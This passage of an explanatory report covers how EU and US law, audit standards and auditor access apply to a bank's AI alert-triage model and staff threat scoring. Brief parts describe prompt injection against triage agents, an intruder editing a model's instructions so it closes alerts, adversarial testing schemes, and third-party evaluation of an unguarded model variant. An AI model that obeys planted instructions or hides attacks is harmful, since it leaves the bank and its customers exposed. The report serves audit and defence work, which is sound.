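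One AI Act duty already applies to the bank's triage model. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The July amendment softened this duty. The duty does not require any individual to reach a specific level of understanding, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

### Scoring staff as possible insider threats

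An insider-threat tool estimates how likely an employee is to steal data or misuse their access, based on signals such as unusual downloads and late-night logins. Annex III covers systems that monitor or evaluate workers' behaviour, and the Commission's draft gives "employee risk profiling" as an example. But the draft excludes systems that serve only to protect property and company assets. The same software can therefore be covered or excluded, depending on its intended use.

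| Use of the tool | Likely classification under the draft |
|---|---|
| The tool warns an employee who is about to send a file to the wrong person, and tells nobody else | Not high-risk |
| The bank logs transactions only because market-abuse rules require it | Not high-risk |
| The security team uses scores only to choose which access logs to examine | Probably not high-risk |
| Managers see the scores when they appraise staff | High-risk |
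| The personnel department uses the scores to decide whom to dismiss | High-risk |

The third use is the hardest to classify. If the security team examines the logs and finds that an employee copied customer data, the bank may well dismiss that person. One could argue that the evidence in the logs led to the dismissal and the score was used only to protect the bank's assets, or that a system that regularly leads to disciplinary cases is not "exclusively" about assets. The draft doesn't resolve this, so a bank that wants to rely on the exclusion should at least keep the scores away from managers and out of personnel files.

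Job applicants have clearer protection. The European Commission's *Employment* page classifies a background-check tool as high-risk if it rates applicants as low, medium or high risk and recruiters use the ratings as a filter. Calling the check a security measure would probably not change the classification, because the tool still influences who gets the job.

Annex III has an exemption for systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but it does not cover a system that scores staff. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that the exemption excludes systems that profile people, which includes automatically evaluating someone's reliability or behaviour. Under Article 25, the bank would also take on the provider's duties if it changed a system's intended purpose so that the system became high-risk, for instance by using a general log-analysis tool to rate employees.

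### Biometric access control

Like alert triage, a face scanner at the door of the bank's server room is normally not high-risk. Annex III covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. An employee who steps up to a scanner to open a door is actively involved. The Commission's draft excludes a scanner at a power plant, even though the scanner compares each face with those of everyone allowed to enter.

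The classification changes if the bank uses the same technology to find people who are not asking for access. Ceiling cameras that compare every visitor with a database of known fraudsters would be remote identification. A system that serves both purposes would be too. In one of the Commission's examples, a border gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is not high-risk, but it becomes remote identification if it also checks the face against a criminal database.

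Typing rhythm can also be biometric data. A bank may use it to confirm that a customer logging in is the account holder. But the draft classifies using typing rhythm to find out who wrote a fraudulent message as remote identification, so a security team that tried to identify an intruder this way could be operating a high-risk system. Even a system outside the high-risk category needs a legal basis under data protection law, which is especially strict about biometric identification.

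### What the AI Act demands of high-risk systems

If the bank let managers use its threat scores, four articles would determine much of what the provider must build and what the bank must do.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Provider | The system automatically records events throughout its life, so that others can trace its operation and spot risks |
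| 14, human oversight | Provider, for the design | Overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Provider | The system is suitably accurate and resists errors and attacks, and its instructions state how accurate it is |
| 26, conduct of deployers | Bank | The bank follows the instructions, monitors the system and assigns capable overseers |

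Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them during use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*. A provider could meet this requirement with a clear display and a stop button, and the bank could still give its reviewers 72 seconds per case. Article 26 therefore matters just as much, because it requires overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. It does not set a minimum time per case, but the bank would find it hard to argue that an overseer with 72 seconds has the necessary support.

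Article 15 doesn't give a number either. The provider has to state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, but two providers could state very different miss rates and both comply. Because insider threats are as rare as real attacks, a bank should ask for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate instead of accuracy. False alarms matter more here than in alert triage because each one puts an innocent employee under suspicion.

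Article 15 also covers cybersecurity, including protection against manipulated inputs. A product that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is treated as meeting these cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) restates this rule. The rule does not extend to accuracy, so a certificate of a tool's cybersecurity would not be evidence that its scores are right.

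As deployer, the bank would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Article 26*. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*). Six months may be too short for investigating insider theft, which can stay hidden for longer. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system. This rules out secret scoring, which some security teams would prefer because a warned insider may behave more carefully.

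### When these duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended Act, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, such as those that score staff, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

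The Commission wanted the duties' start date to depend on when the standards became available. Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if standards are missing. Only one of the planned standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the bank bought a staff-scoring tool in November 2027, the duties would not apply unless the tool's design changed significantly. Cuatrecasas adds that the provider could keep selling the same model of the system after the date without complying.

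It is unclear how long this exemption lasts for a tool built on a language model. A provider may replace the underlying model several times a year, and at least some of these replacements probably count as significant changes in design. A small update might not, and the amended text doesn't define which changes are significant. A bank that relies on the exemption should have its provider report every change of model and explain why it is not significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

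### Duties under DORA and NIS2

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. It covers their information technology with or without AI, so it applies to the bank's triage model regardless of the model's risk category.

| What DORA requires | What follows for the triage model |
|---|---|
| The management body approves and oversees how the bank manages technology risk, and bears ultimate responsibility for it | The board can't leave automatic closure entirely to the security team |
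| The bank regularly tests its mechanisms for detecting attacks | The tests have to include the model, since it decides which detections reach a person |
| The bank records, tests and approves changes to its systems | A new model version needs a test before it closes alerts |
| The bank remains fully responsible when it uses a supplier | The vendor's mistake does not excuse the bank |
| Contracts for critical or important functions set precise performance targets and give the bank audit rights | The bank has a legal reason to demand a maximum miss rate |

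The right-hand column is an interpretation, because DORA does not mention language models. The last row applies only if the model supports a function whose failure would seriously impair the bank's services or finances. A model that closes alerts about the payments system very likely does. A supervisor might well object to the contract in the earlier example, because the vendor promised no maximum miss rate.

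Systems that support such functions must be tested at least once a year. Supervisors also select certain financial firms, typically the larger ones, to undergo threat-led penetration tests at least every three years. In these tests, specialists imitate real attackers against live systems. The tests are valuable for evaluating triage because the alerts come from a realistic attack, and the firm can check afterwards which ones the model closed. But a single exercise covers too few intrusions to estimate a miss rate.

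NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive. For banks, DORA replaces its rules on risk management and incident reporting. But NIS2 also covers companies that run security operations for others, so it may bind the bank's vendor. Managers of covered companies must approve and oversee the security measures and take training, and member states must make it possible to hold these managers liable. As a directive, NIS2 works through national laws, which were due by October 2024 but were late in many countries.

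A more detailed EU implementing regulation from 2024 requires companies that manage security for others to monitor their systems in a way that minimises both false positives and false negatives. This is probably as close as EU law comes to regulating the miss rate, but "minimises" doesn't specify how low the rate must be. The rule also applies to the vendor's own systems, so the bank still needs its own contract terms for the alerts that the vendor's product closes.

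### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the triage model as soon as alerts contain personal data, such as usernames. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Closing an alert about a server doesn't normally affect anyone in this way. Freezing a customer's account because the logins look suspicious probably does, if the customer can't pay rent as a result. Suspending an employee because of a threat score almost certainly does.

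Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis for scoring staff, because few employees feel free to refuse their employer. Where the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so a bank should check the current wording before relying on any of these grounds.

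Having a manager sign every suspension is a risky way for a bank to try to avoid Article 22. Under the SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, described at the start, a credit score counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Suppose the vendor's tool flags 100 employees over several years, and the security manager suspends 97 of them after a glance at the score. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score itself is the decision, and the manager's approval makes little difference. If the manager instead examined the logs in each case and suspended only 30 people, the score would have been a reason to investigate. These numbers are invented, and the CJEU set no percentage. The case concerned credit contracts, so applying it to employment is an inference, but a natural one because Article 22 covers both.

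The rate of agreement alone can't show how much the manager relied on the score, so the bank needs records of what the manager looked at and some cases where the manager disagreed. Guidance from European data protection authorities also requires that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that the review be more than a token one.

A staff-scoring tool stays in the AI Act's high-risk category even if a human reviews its output, but Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover the resulting decisions if the reviewer really makes them.

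### The United States

The United States has no general federal law equivalent to the AI Act. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which binds federal agencies but not private banks. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety or critical infrastructure.

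For those systems, agencies must test before deployment, assess the impact, monitor performance, train operators and provide human oversight. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though officials can grant waivers. The memorandum excludes national security systems. Its definition of high impact also covers effects on sensitive government information, so an agency's alert-triage model could qualify. The memorandum may therefore cover some security tools that the AI Act does not, since the Act leaves out most tools that only do cybersecurity.

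In 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk that banks long followed. It recommended that people who did not build a model check its design, data and results, and keep checking them during use. In April 2026, the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance therefore does not cover a language model that a US bank uses for triage, although independent checking is as useful for that model as for any other.

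Supervisory guidance of this kind does not have the force of law, but US banks must also meet security standards that are enforceable. These standards require banks to test key controls regularly, have independent people conduct or review the tests, and oversee their suppliers. A bank that let an untested model close alerts could breach them even though no model-risk guidance mentions the model.

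California's privacy agency adopted binding rules on automated decisions in 2025. From 1 January 2027, companies covered by the state's privacy law must notify people before using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions about them, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Significant decisions include hiring, promotion, suspension, dismissal and access to loans and financial services, but not closing a security alert.

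The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test resembles the European one for meaningful review, but it is written into the rule itself. Much of a bank's customer data is exempt because federal financial privacy law covers it, but data about the bank's Californian employees is not. The rules could therefore cover an insider-threat score that led directly to suspensions.

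### Which duties are binding?

The table applies these rules to the EU bank in the example, assuming that it also has some employees in California.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Binding | Applies to the triage model |
| GDPR, including Article 22 | Binding | Article 22 applies if an automated decision significantly affects a person |
| AI Act, staff understanding of AI | Binding | Applies to everyone who works with the model |
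| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably not for triage, but possibly for staff scoring |
| NIS2 | Binding through national laws | May apply to the vendor |
| Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems | Not binding | Useful for classifying borderline cases |
| OMB M-25-21 | Binding on US federal agencies only | None |
| US model-risk guidance | Not binding, and excludes generative AI | A voluntary source of good practice |
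| California's rules on automated decisions | Binding, with the main duties from January 2027 | May apply to scoring of Californian staff |

The bank can make voluntary practices binding on its vendor by writing them into the contract. For example, if the contract requires an independent check of every new model version, the vendor has to allow one, even though no law discussed here explicitly requires it.

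## Which audit standards apply, and what does each one attest?

A vendor facing such a contract clause may offer its certificates instead of an independent check. These can be worth having, but no established audit standard requires the auditor to measure how many attacks a model misses. Most of these audits examine how a company runs its processes. A few newer schemes test AI agents, but mainly for resistance to manipulation rather than triage quality.

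### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation develops, supplies or uses AI. According to ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), it provides a way to manage AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The bank could be certified as a user of AI and the vendor as a provider, and the two certificates would cover different work.

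An organisation that follows the standard goes through a repeating cycle:

1. It decides which of its activities the management system covers, and records this scope.
2. Its top managers adopt an AI policy, set objectives and assign responsibilities.
3. It sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks and chooses controls to reduce them.
4. It operates the controls and monitors the results.
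5. Internal auditors check the management system, managers review the findings, and the organisation corrects what went wrong.

The standard, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), requires a risk assessment and a separate impact assessment. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which the organisation judges by its own criteria. An impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, groups and society. For the triage vendor, losing customers after a missed attack is a risk. The impact assessment would have to consider the bank's customers, who might lose their savings, and any employee who comes under suspicion because of a false alarm. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments, but nobody can obtain a certificate against it. A vendor can hardly estimate the likelihood of harm without knowing the miss rate, but it could complete both assessments by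 simply labelling that likelihood "unlikely".

An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). The objectives cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle, data, information for users and other affected parties, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. The organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls and can add its own. It compares the controls it needs with the list, then explains each inclusion or omission in a statement of applicability.

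The verification and validation control comes closest to measuring a miss rate. Cyberday's *A.6.2.4*, a software vendor's summary of this control, describes documented test procedures and explicit standards for how and when to apply them. The organisation sets those standards itself, so it also chooses any limit on the error rate.

Internal audits take place at intervals the organisation plans. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, they check whether the management system meets the organisation's own requirements and those of ISO/IEC 42001, and whether staff follow it. An outside certification body then audits processes, documents and practices. Dhiman adds that a certificate is typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit every year. The vendor may replace its model several times between those audits.

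### Who checks the certifiers?

Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue certificates, and the organisation seeking the certificate pays them. Since July 2025, these bodies have had AI-specific rules in ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025). The standard adds to the general rules for certifying management systems and covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, audit length and certificate content. Auditors who certified a vendor in 2024 may have met only the general rules.

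Under ISO's final draft, the length of an audit depends first on how many people work on the organisation's AI systems, and can then be adjusted for other listed factors. This suits an audit of processes, since more people usually means more to examine. But the number of employees is a poor guide to how much damage a vendor's product could do, since a vendor with 12 employees could close alerts for 50 banks.

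Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess the certifiers. The certifiers examine the vendor, and the vendor tests the model. Only the vendor has to run the model on any alerts, however strict the other two checks are.

ISO/IEC 42006 allows a management-system certificate to count towards a product certificate, to avoid duplicate tests. If the vendor offers the bank a product certificate, the bank should therefore ask which tests the assessor ran on the product and which conclusions came from the earlier audit of the vendor's processes.

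### How a vendor could pass with a 40% miss rate

Suppose the vendor's model escalates 1.2% of harmless alerts and misses 40% of attacks, about as many as the simplest design in the ALERT-BENCH test. At the bank, it would close alerts for four real attacks a day, or about 1,460 a year. The invented entries below show how the vendor could still satisfy a certifier.

| Part of the standard | What the vendor does |
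|---|---|
| Scope | Covers the development and operation of the triage product |
| Objective | Sets a target of at least 98% correct verdicts |
| Risk criteria | Accepts missed attacks because customers have other defences |
| Impact assessment | Describes the harm to bank customers and rates it as unlikely |
| Verification | Tests each version on 10,000 alerts, ten of them from attacks, and records the score of 98.8% |
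| Monitoring | Counts the closed alerts that customers reopen, and finds very few |
| Internal audit | Confirms that staff followed every procedure |

The score is correct. The model makes 121 mistakes in 10,000 verdicts, missing four attacks and raising 117 false alarms. A model that missed only 3.1% of attacks would also score 98.8%, so the vendor's target doesn't distinguish a good model from a terrible one. The monitoring is no better, because customers rarely learn about an attack that the model closed.

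ISO/IEC 42001 defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. This vendor has done both. The certifier would object if the vendor had skipped the tests, or if it had set a 5% limit on the miss rate and then ignored a result of 40%.

A good auditor might still object, because the standard requires risk criteria that help distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and overall accuracy is useless for this when attacks are so rare. Noticing this takes technical competence, which is a good reason for the rules in ISO/IEC 42006. But another vendor with a miss rate of 1% could hold an identical certificate, so the bank can't infer the miss rate from it. The bank needs to see the vendor's objectives, test plan and results.

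The bank should also read the certificate's scope, because a vendor may hold a valid certificate that covers only its customer-service chatbot and display the logo beside its triage product.

Testing has separate standards. An ISO/IEC specification, described in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, covers test plans, test design and records of results. NIST has outlined a standard for evaluating AI that would help organisations derive tests from their objectives. These documents could improve the vendor's test, but a certifier checking compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 would not normally run that test.

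### ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation protects information. Much as under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls and compares them with a list. The list contains the 93 controls that the auditors in the *ReCon* study looked for in security policies. An outside certification body examines documents and records, interviews staff and observes how they work.

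For a triage vendor, this audit would cover, among other things, who may change the model's instructions and how the vendor protects the bank's logs. Both are important; for example, an intruder who could edit the instructions could make the model close any alert. However, a well-protected model can still misjudge alerts.

The "SOC" in SOC 2 stands for System and Organization Controls, not security operations centre. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the criteria. The vendor hires an independent accounting firm, which examines the vendor's controls and gives an opinion on them. The result is a report, not a certificate, and customers can usually read it if they agree to keep it confidential. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity.

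The two types of report differ in whether the auditor examines only a control's design or also its operation. Suppose the vendor has a rule that an engineer must test each new model version on 400 staged attacks before it goes live. The design is sound if following this rule would stop a bad version. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design as of one date. That opinion could be entirely favourable even if the vendor wrote the rule last week and has never applied it.

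A Type 2 report also covers whether the control operated over a period, often six to twelve months. The auditor might obtain a list of the 12 versions released in that period and look for a test record dated before each release. If one version went live untested, the report lists an exception, which the bank can read even when the overall opinion is favourable. An auditor could check the promised 30 days' notice in the same way. In the earlier example of the missed attack, this check could have revealed that the vendor was switching versions without telling customers, though perhaps not in time to prevent the theft.

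Even in a Type 2 report, the auditor normally checks that the vendor ran the test and followed its own rule about the result, but does not repeat the 400 attacks. An examination that includes processing integrity, which concerns whether processing is complete, valid and accurate, could come closer to assessing the miss rate. If the vendor promised its customers a maximum miss rate, the auditor might have to examine how the vendor keeps that promise, but without such a promise there may be little to examine.

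A SOC 2 report lists the controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate. If these include human review of every closed alert, the bank's plan to remove that review would undermine an assumption behind the auditor's opinion. The report also names the vendor's suppliers and states whether the examination included their controls. A vendor that builds on another company's language model may exclude that company, in which case the auditor has not examined how that company trains, tests or updates the model that judges the alerts.

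### Frameworks that guide without certifying

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and has no certificate. It groups the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies and decide who is responsible.
- Map: establish what the system is for, whom it affects and what its errors could cost.
- Measure: test the system and track its risks.
- Manage: decide whether to use the system, and respond to the most serious risks.

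This framework comes closer to providing a miss rate than ISO/IEC 42001 does. According to NIST's comparison of the two, under the Measure function the organisation demonstrates the system's performance in conditions similar to actual use, documents how far the results apply beyond the test, and records any risks it cannot measure. People who did not develop the system take part in regular assessments. A bank following this framework would have to work out what a test result means at its own base rate of 0.1% before relying on a test in which 18% of the alerts came from attacks.

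The NIST framework sets no minimum performance, and it allows qualitative as well as quantitative measures. A vendor's claim that its product is "aligned with the NIST framework" is normally the vendor's own judgement, so the bank should ask for the measurements.

The bank also cannot assume that an ISO certificate covers the same ground. NIST's comparison, based on a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001, pairs the outcome about realistic performance measurement with passages on data quality and on operation and monitoring. An organisation could act on both passages without counting missed attacks. Dhiman warns that such comparison tables can make the frameworks look interchangeable, although they govern different things. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation, the NIST framework to managing risk throughout a system's life, and the EU's AI Act to particular systems and the companies that provide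 or use them.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an accountability framework for AI in 2021. Its four principles are governance, data, performance and monitoring. Unlike the NIST framework, it was written for auditors as well as managers. For each practice, it lists questions to ask and procedures for collecting evidence.

Under the performance principle, an auditor examines both the components and the complete system. At the bank, these would be the language model and the whole triage product, with its search tools and instructions. The auditor would ask which metrics the bank chose, why they suit the purpose and what the results were. The answers could show that the vendor's accuracy target is useless, although GAO sets no limit on errors either. The framework is older than ChatGPT, so an auditor would have to add tests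 for newer problems such as prompt injection.

### NIST's drafts on AI in cyber defence

The NIST document that best fits the bank's plan, the Cyber AI Profile, is still a preliminary draft, dated December 2025. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and its "Defend" area includes both sorting alerts and supporting compliance assessments. NIST intends to publish an initial public draft next. It held three working sessions on the next version in April and May 2026 and is still reviewing comments, according to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. The name has changed from "AI" to "SI" under an executive order of 29 September 2026.

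For the Defend area, Megas and colleagues suggest several measures that a bank could turn into audit criteria:

- Run prompt tests and adversarial tests before deployment, and block deployment if safety or quality drops.
- Have people validate the triage of incident reports.
- Check the AI's estimates of how far an attack has spread against ground truth, meaning independently established facts.
- Report the AI's findings with their context and a confidence score.
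- Keep the inputs, outputs and decision chains.
- Define in advance when to roll back an AI component.

The draft also assigns its categories priorities from 1 to 3. It puts human validation of incident reports in a priority 1 category and tests that can block deployment in a priority 2 category. This order seems wrong for a bank that wants to close alerts automatically, because people who review incident reports never see what the model closed. The draft recommends passing misclassified incidents to human analysts early, but someone has to notice the misclassification first. The draft gives no figure for how much quality may drop before the bank has to stop.

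NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. It renamed this project in October 2026, according to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The planned overlays cover five uses, including assistants built on language models, single agents and groups of agents. The bank's triage model would fall under one or more of these.

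None of the relevant overlays has a draft yet. The latest text, a January 2026 outline (NIST, 2026), is about predictive AI, and its two examples are forecasting when machines need maintenance and screening job applicants. NIST planned to release the first two volumes for public comment by its third fiscal quarter, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. In late October, the project page still offered only the outline.

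The sample controls in the outline include giving users and models as few access rights as possible, analysing the impact of changes and setting quality metrics for development. The overlays concentrate on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They should make it harder for an attacker to tamper with the bank's model, but they do not test its verdicts. In control numbers such as SI-04, "SI" stands for system and information integrity.

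### Newer schemes for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a standard specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, introduced it in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor examines the audited company's policies and controls, and outside testers try to manipulate the agent, provoke harmful or false answers and make it misuse its tools.

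The certificate lasts a year, but the company has to repeat these tests at least every three months. This schedule suits language models much better than a three-year certificate does. Outsiders also run the product, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor SOC 2 requires.

The bank would still need to see what the testers did. Resistance to prompt injection matters for triage, but an agent can resist every planted instruction and still close 40% of attacks because its searches return nothing. A standard test for false statements might not catch this either. AIUC-1 also provides for outside testing of customer-defined risks. The bank could ask the vendor to include missed attacks, with enough independent attacks in the test to support a useful upper bound on the miss rate.

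The company that wants the certificate pays the auditor and the testers. The link to insurance could make the scheme stricter, because an insurer that insures unreliable agents has to pay for their mistakes. But anyone who earns money from certificates has a reason to want many companies to pass. Which incentive is stronger will depend on who bears the insured losses.

The Cloud Security Alliance launched its STAR for AI programme in October 2025. At the first level, a company answers a questionnaire about its AI controls and publishes the answers in a register. The questionnaire is based on a catalogue of 243 control objectives. At launch, the second level also required the company to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and pass an automated check of its answers.

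A language model performs that check. It can spot vague or incomplete answers, but a company's description of its own controls remains weak evidence. The programme does not include a test of the company's AI product. The company pays the certification body for the ISO audit and pays the Cloud Security Alliance for the automated check unless its membership covers the cost. Customers can still compare the published answers with those of other vendors and hold the company to them.

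### European standards for the AI Act

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the AI Act's broad requirements for high-risk systems into technical specifications. A committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC writes them at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that any system that meets it also meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. Most of the planned standards are late.

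The bank's triage model almost certainly doesn't need these standards, because it is not high-risk. They would matter for a tool that scores staff as possible insider threats. Depending on the system, the provider or an outside body designated by a member state would check conformity. A standard on accuracy could make providers measure and report errors more consistently, but it is unlikely to set one maximum miss rate for systems as different as exam graders and staff monitors.

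CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, without changes, in March 2026. This does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act, which is newer than the standard's text, and vendors may cause confusion by citing its European status. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) note in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that ISO/IEC 42001 is not a technical specification for individual AI systems, so a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the Act.

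### The standards compared

In the table, "error rate" means the share of wrong verdicts in the system's actual task, such as alert triage.

| Standard or scheme | Subject | Examiner and evidence | Does the examiner measure the error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Certification body, from documents, interviews and observed practice | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation protects information | Certification body, from the same kinds of evidence | No |
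| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of controls on one date | Accounting firm, from documents and inspection | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation of controls over a period | Accounting firm, from samples of records | Normally not |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Management of a system's risks | The organisation itself, from its own tests and records | Only if it chooses to |
| GAO framework | Governance, data, performance and monitoring | Government or other auditors, from documents, interviews and test results | Possibly, but they may rely on existing results |
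| NIST profile and overlays | Security of AI, and AI used for security | Nobody formally, since both are drafts | No |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Outside auditor and outside testers, from documents and tests of the agent | For some failures, but missed attacks only if someone adds them |
| STAR for AI | A company's AI controls | The company and an automated check; a certification body at the second level | No |
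| European harmonised standards | High-risk systems and their providers | The provider or an outside body, from documents and tests | It depends on standards that are mostly unfinished |

Where an outside examiner is involved, the examined company normally pays. GAO is the main exception, since Congress funds it.

### What an audit of processes can find

Management-system audits are useful because they can uncover problems that a model test can't. A test shows only how one version of a model handled one set of cases. An auditor who interviews staff and compares records could find that the vendor switches versions without notice, that analysts have 72 seconds for each alert, that nobody has the authority to stop automatic closure at three in the morning, or that the vendor ran the test five times and reported only the best result.

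Good processes also stay useful for longer than a test result. If the vendor reliably tests every version and withdraws the bad ones, the bank has some protection against the next update too. Most of the failures behind the hypothetical €3 million theft were process failures.

One objection to audits is that they can reward a company for producing the right records, whether or not its product works. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". A vendor that expects an audit has good reason to write policies and collect signatures, since auditors can easily check these. Looking for attacks that the model missed is harder and may produce embarrassing results. The paper also points out that AI auditing lacks the standard tools and metrics of older fields such as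 financial auditing.

Autischer and colleagues provide some evidence that documents are not enough. They assessed a system that recognises emotions in faces, using a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, this catalogue covers the technical properties of a particular system. They found that the test data contained too little information about people's age and race to judge whether the system was fair. While they were improving the system, technical tests exposed further problems with its documentation, test procedures and consistency. The researchers rebuilt and assessed this one small system themselves, and covered only two of the catalogue's six areas. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could discover inconsistent performance without running the system.

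The objection is therefore right about what a certificate proves, but the bank can make the vendor's management system more useful. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the vendor to identify the relevant requirements of interested parties, including customers, and decide which ones its management system will address. The bank could write a maximum miss rate into the contract and require the vendor to adopt it as a formal objective and test every new version against it. The certifier would still not run the test. But if the vendor stopped testing, or kept selling a version that failed, it would be breaking its own rules, and the certifier would have a good chance of discovering this at the next surveillance audit.

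## What must an auditor be able to see, before approval and after it?

A certifier can discover that a vendor stopped testing new versions only if the vendor has to show its test records. Auditors can conclude only what their access supports, so a bank that relies on someone else's audit of its triage product should ask what the auditor could see.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can do | A claim this can support | What stays hidden |
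|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send in alerts and read the verdicts | "The product missed 7 of these 225 attacks" | How it reached the verdicts, and often which version gave them |
| Whole deployed system | Read the instructions, watch the searches, change one part at a time | "Most misses follow an empty search, in the configuration the bank uses" | Tests that the vendor ran but did not report |
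| Developer's records | Read test plans, all results, change logs and incident reports | "The vendor tested every version before release" | How the product handles the bank's own alerts |
| Model's internals | Examine the model's parameters and its calculations as it reads an alert | "A ticket number in a log field changes these calculations" | What the search tools and filters around the model do |

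An auditor who sees only outputs can measure the miss rate, which is the figure the bank needs most, but can't tell a sound verdict from a lucky one. If the product closes a harmless alert after an empty search, the verdict looks correct. An auditor who could also see the searches would recognise the same behaviour that led the agents in ALERT-BENCH to close alerts about real attacks.

Neumann and Singh argue that most audits either test a language model by itself or treat the finished application as a black box, and so overlook how the parts affect one another. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another service classifies the case as a crisis, and the result is a formal report about a moment of stress. Something similar could happen at the bank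 if a filter deleted suspicious text from log fields to protect the model from prompt injection. The filter and the model might each pass their own tests, yet the model could close an alert because the filter had deleted the evidence of the attack.

More access to the model doesn't solve this, because an auditor can examine every parameter of an open model and may still know nothing about the software that a vendor has built around it. For the bank's purposes, access to the deployed system is therefore more useful than access to the model's internals. The internals are most useful for constructing the strongest possible attack, but researchers can't yet reliably tell from them why a model reached a verdict.

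Evaluators often get a mixture of these levels. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, query the finished model and a "railfree" version and read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up the coding software around the model and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risks. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses part of a risk report by Anthropic, the reviewers saw five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence. The bank's auditor should do the same, because readers can't check those conclusions.

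### The record of one decision

Before approval, an auditor can run the product as often as necessary. After approval, someone may have to explain why one alert was closed weeks earlier, using only what the system saved. The entries below are invented and describe the alert from the earlier example of the €3 million theft.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
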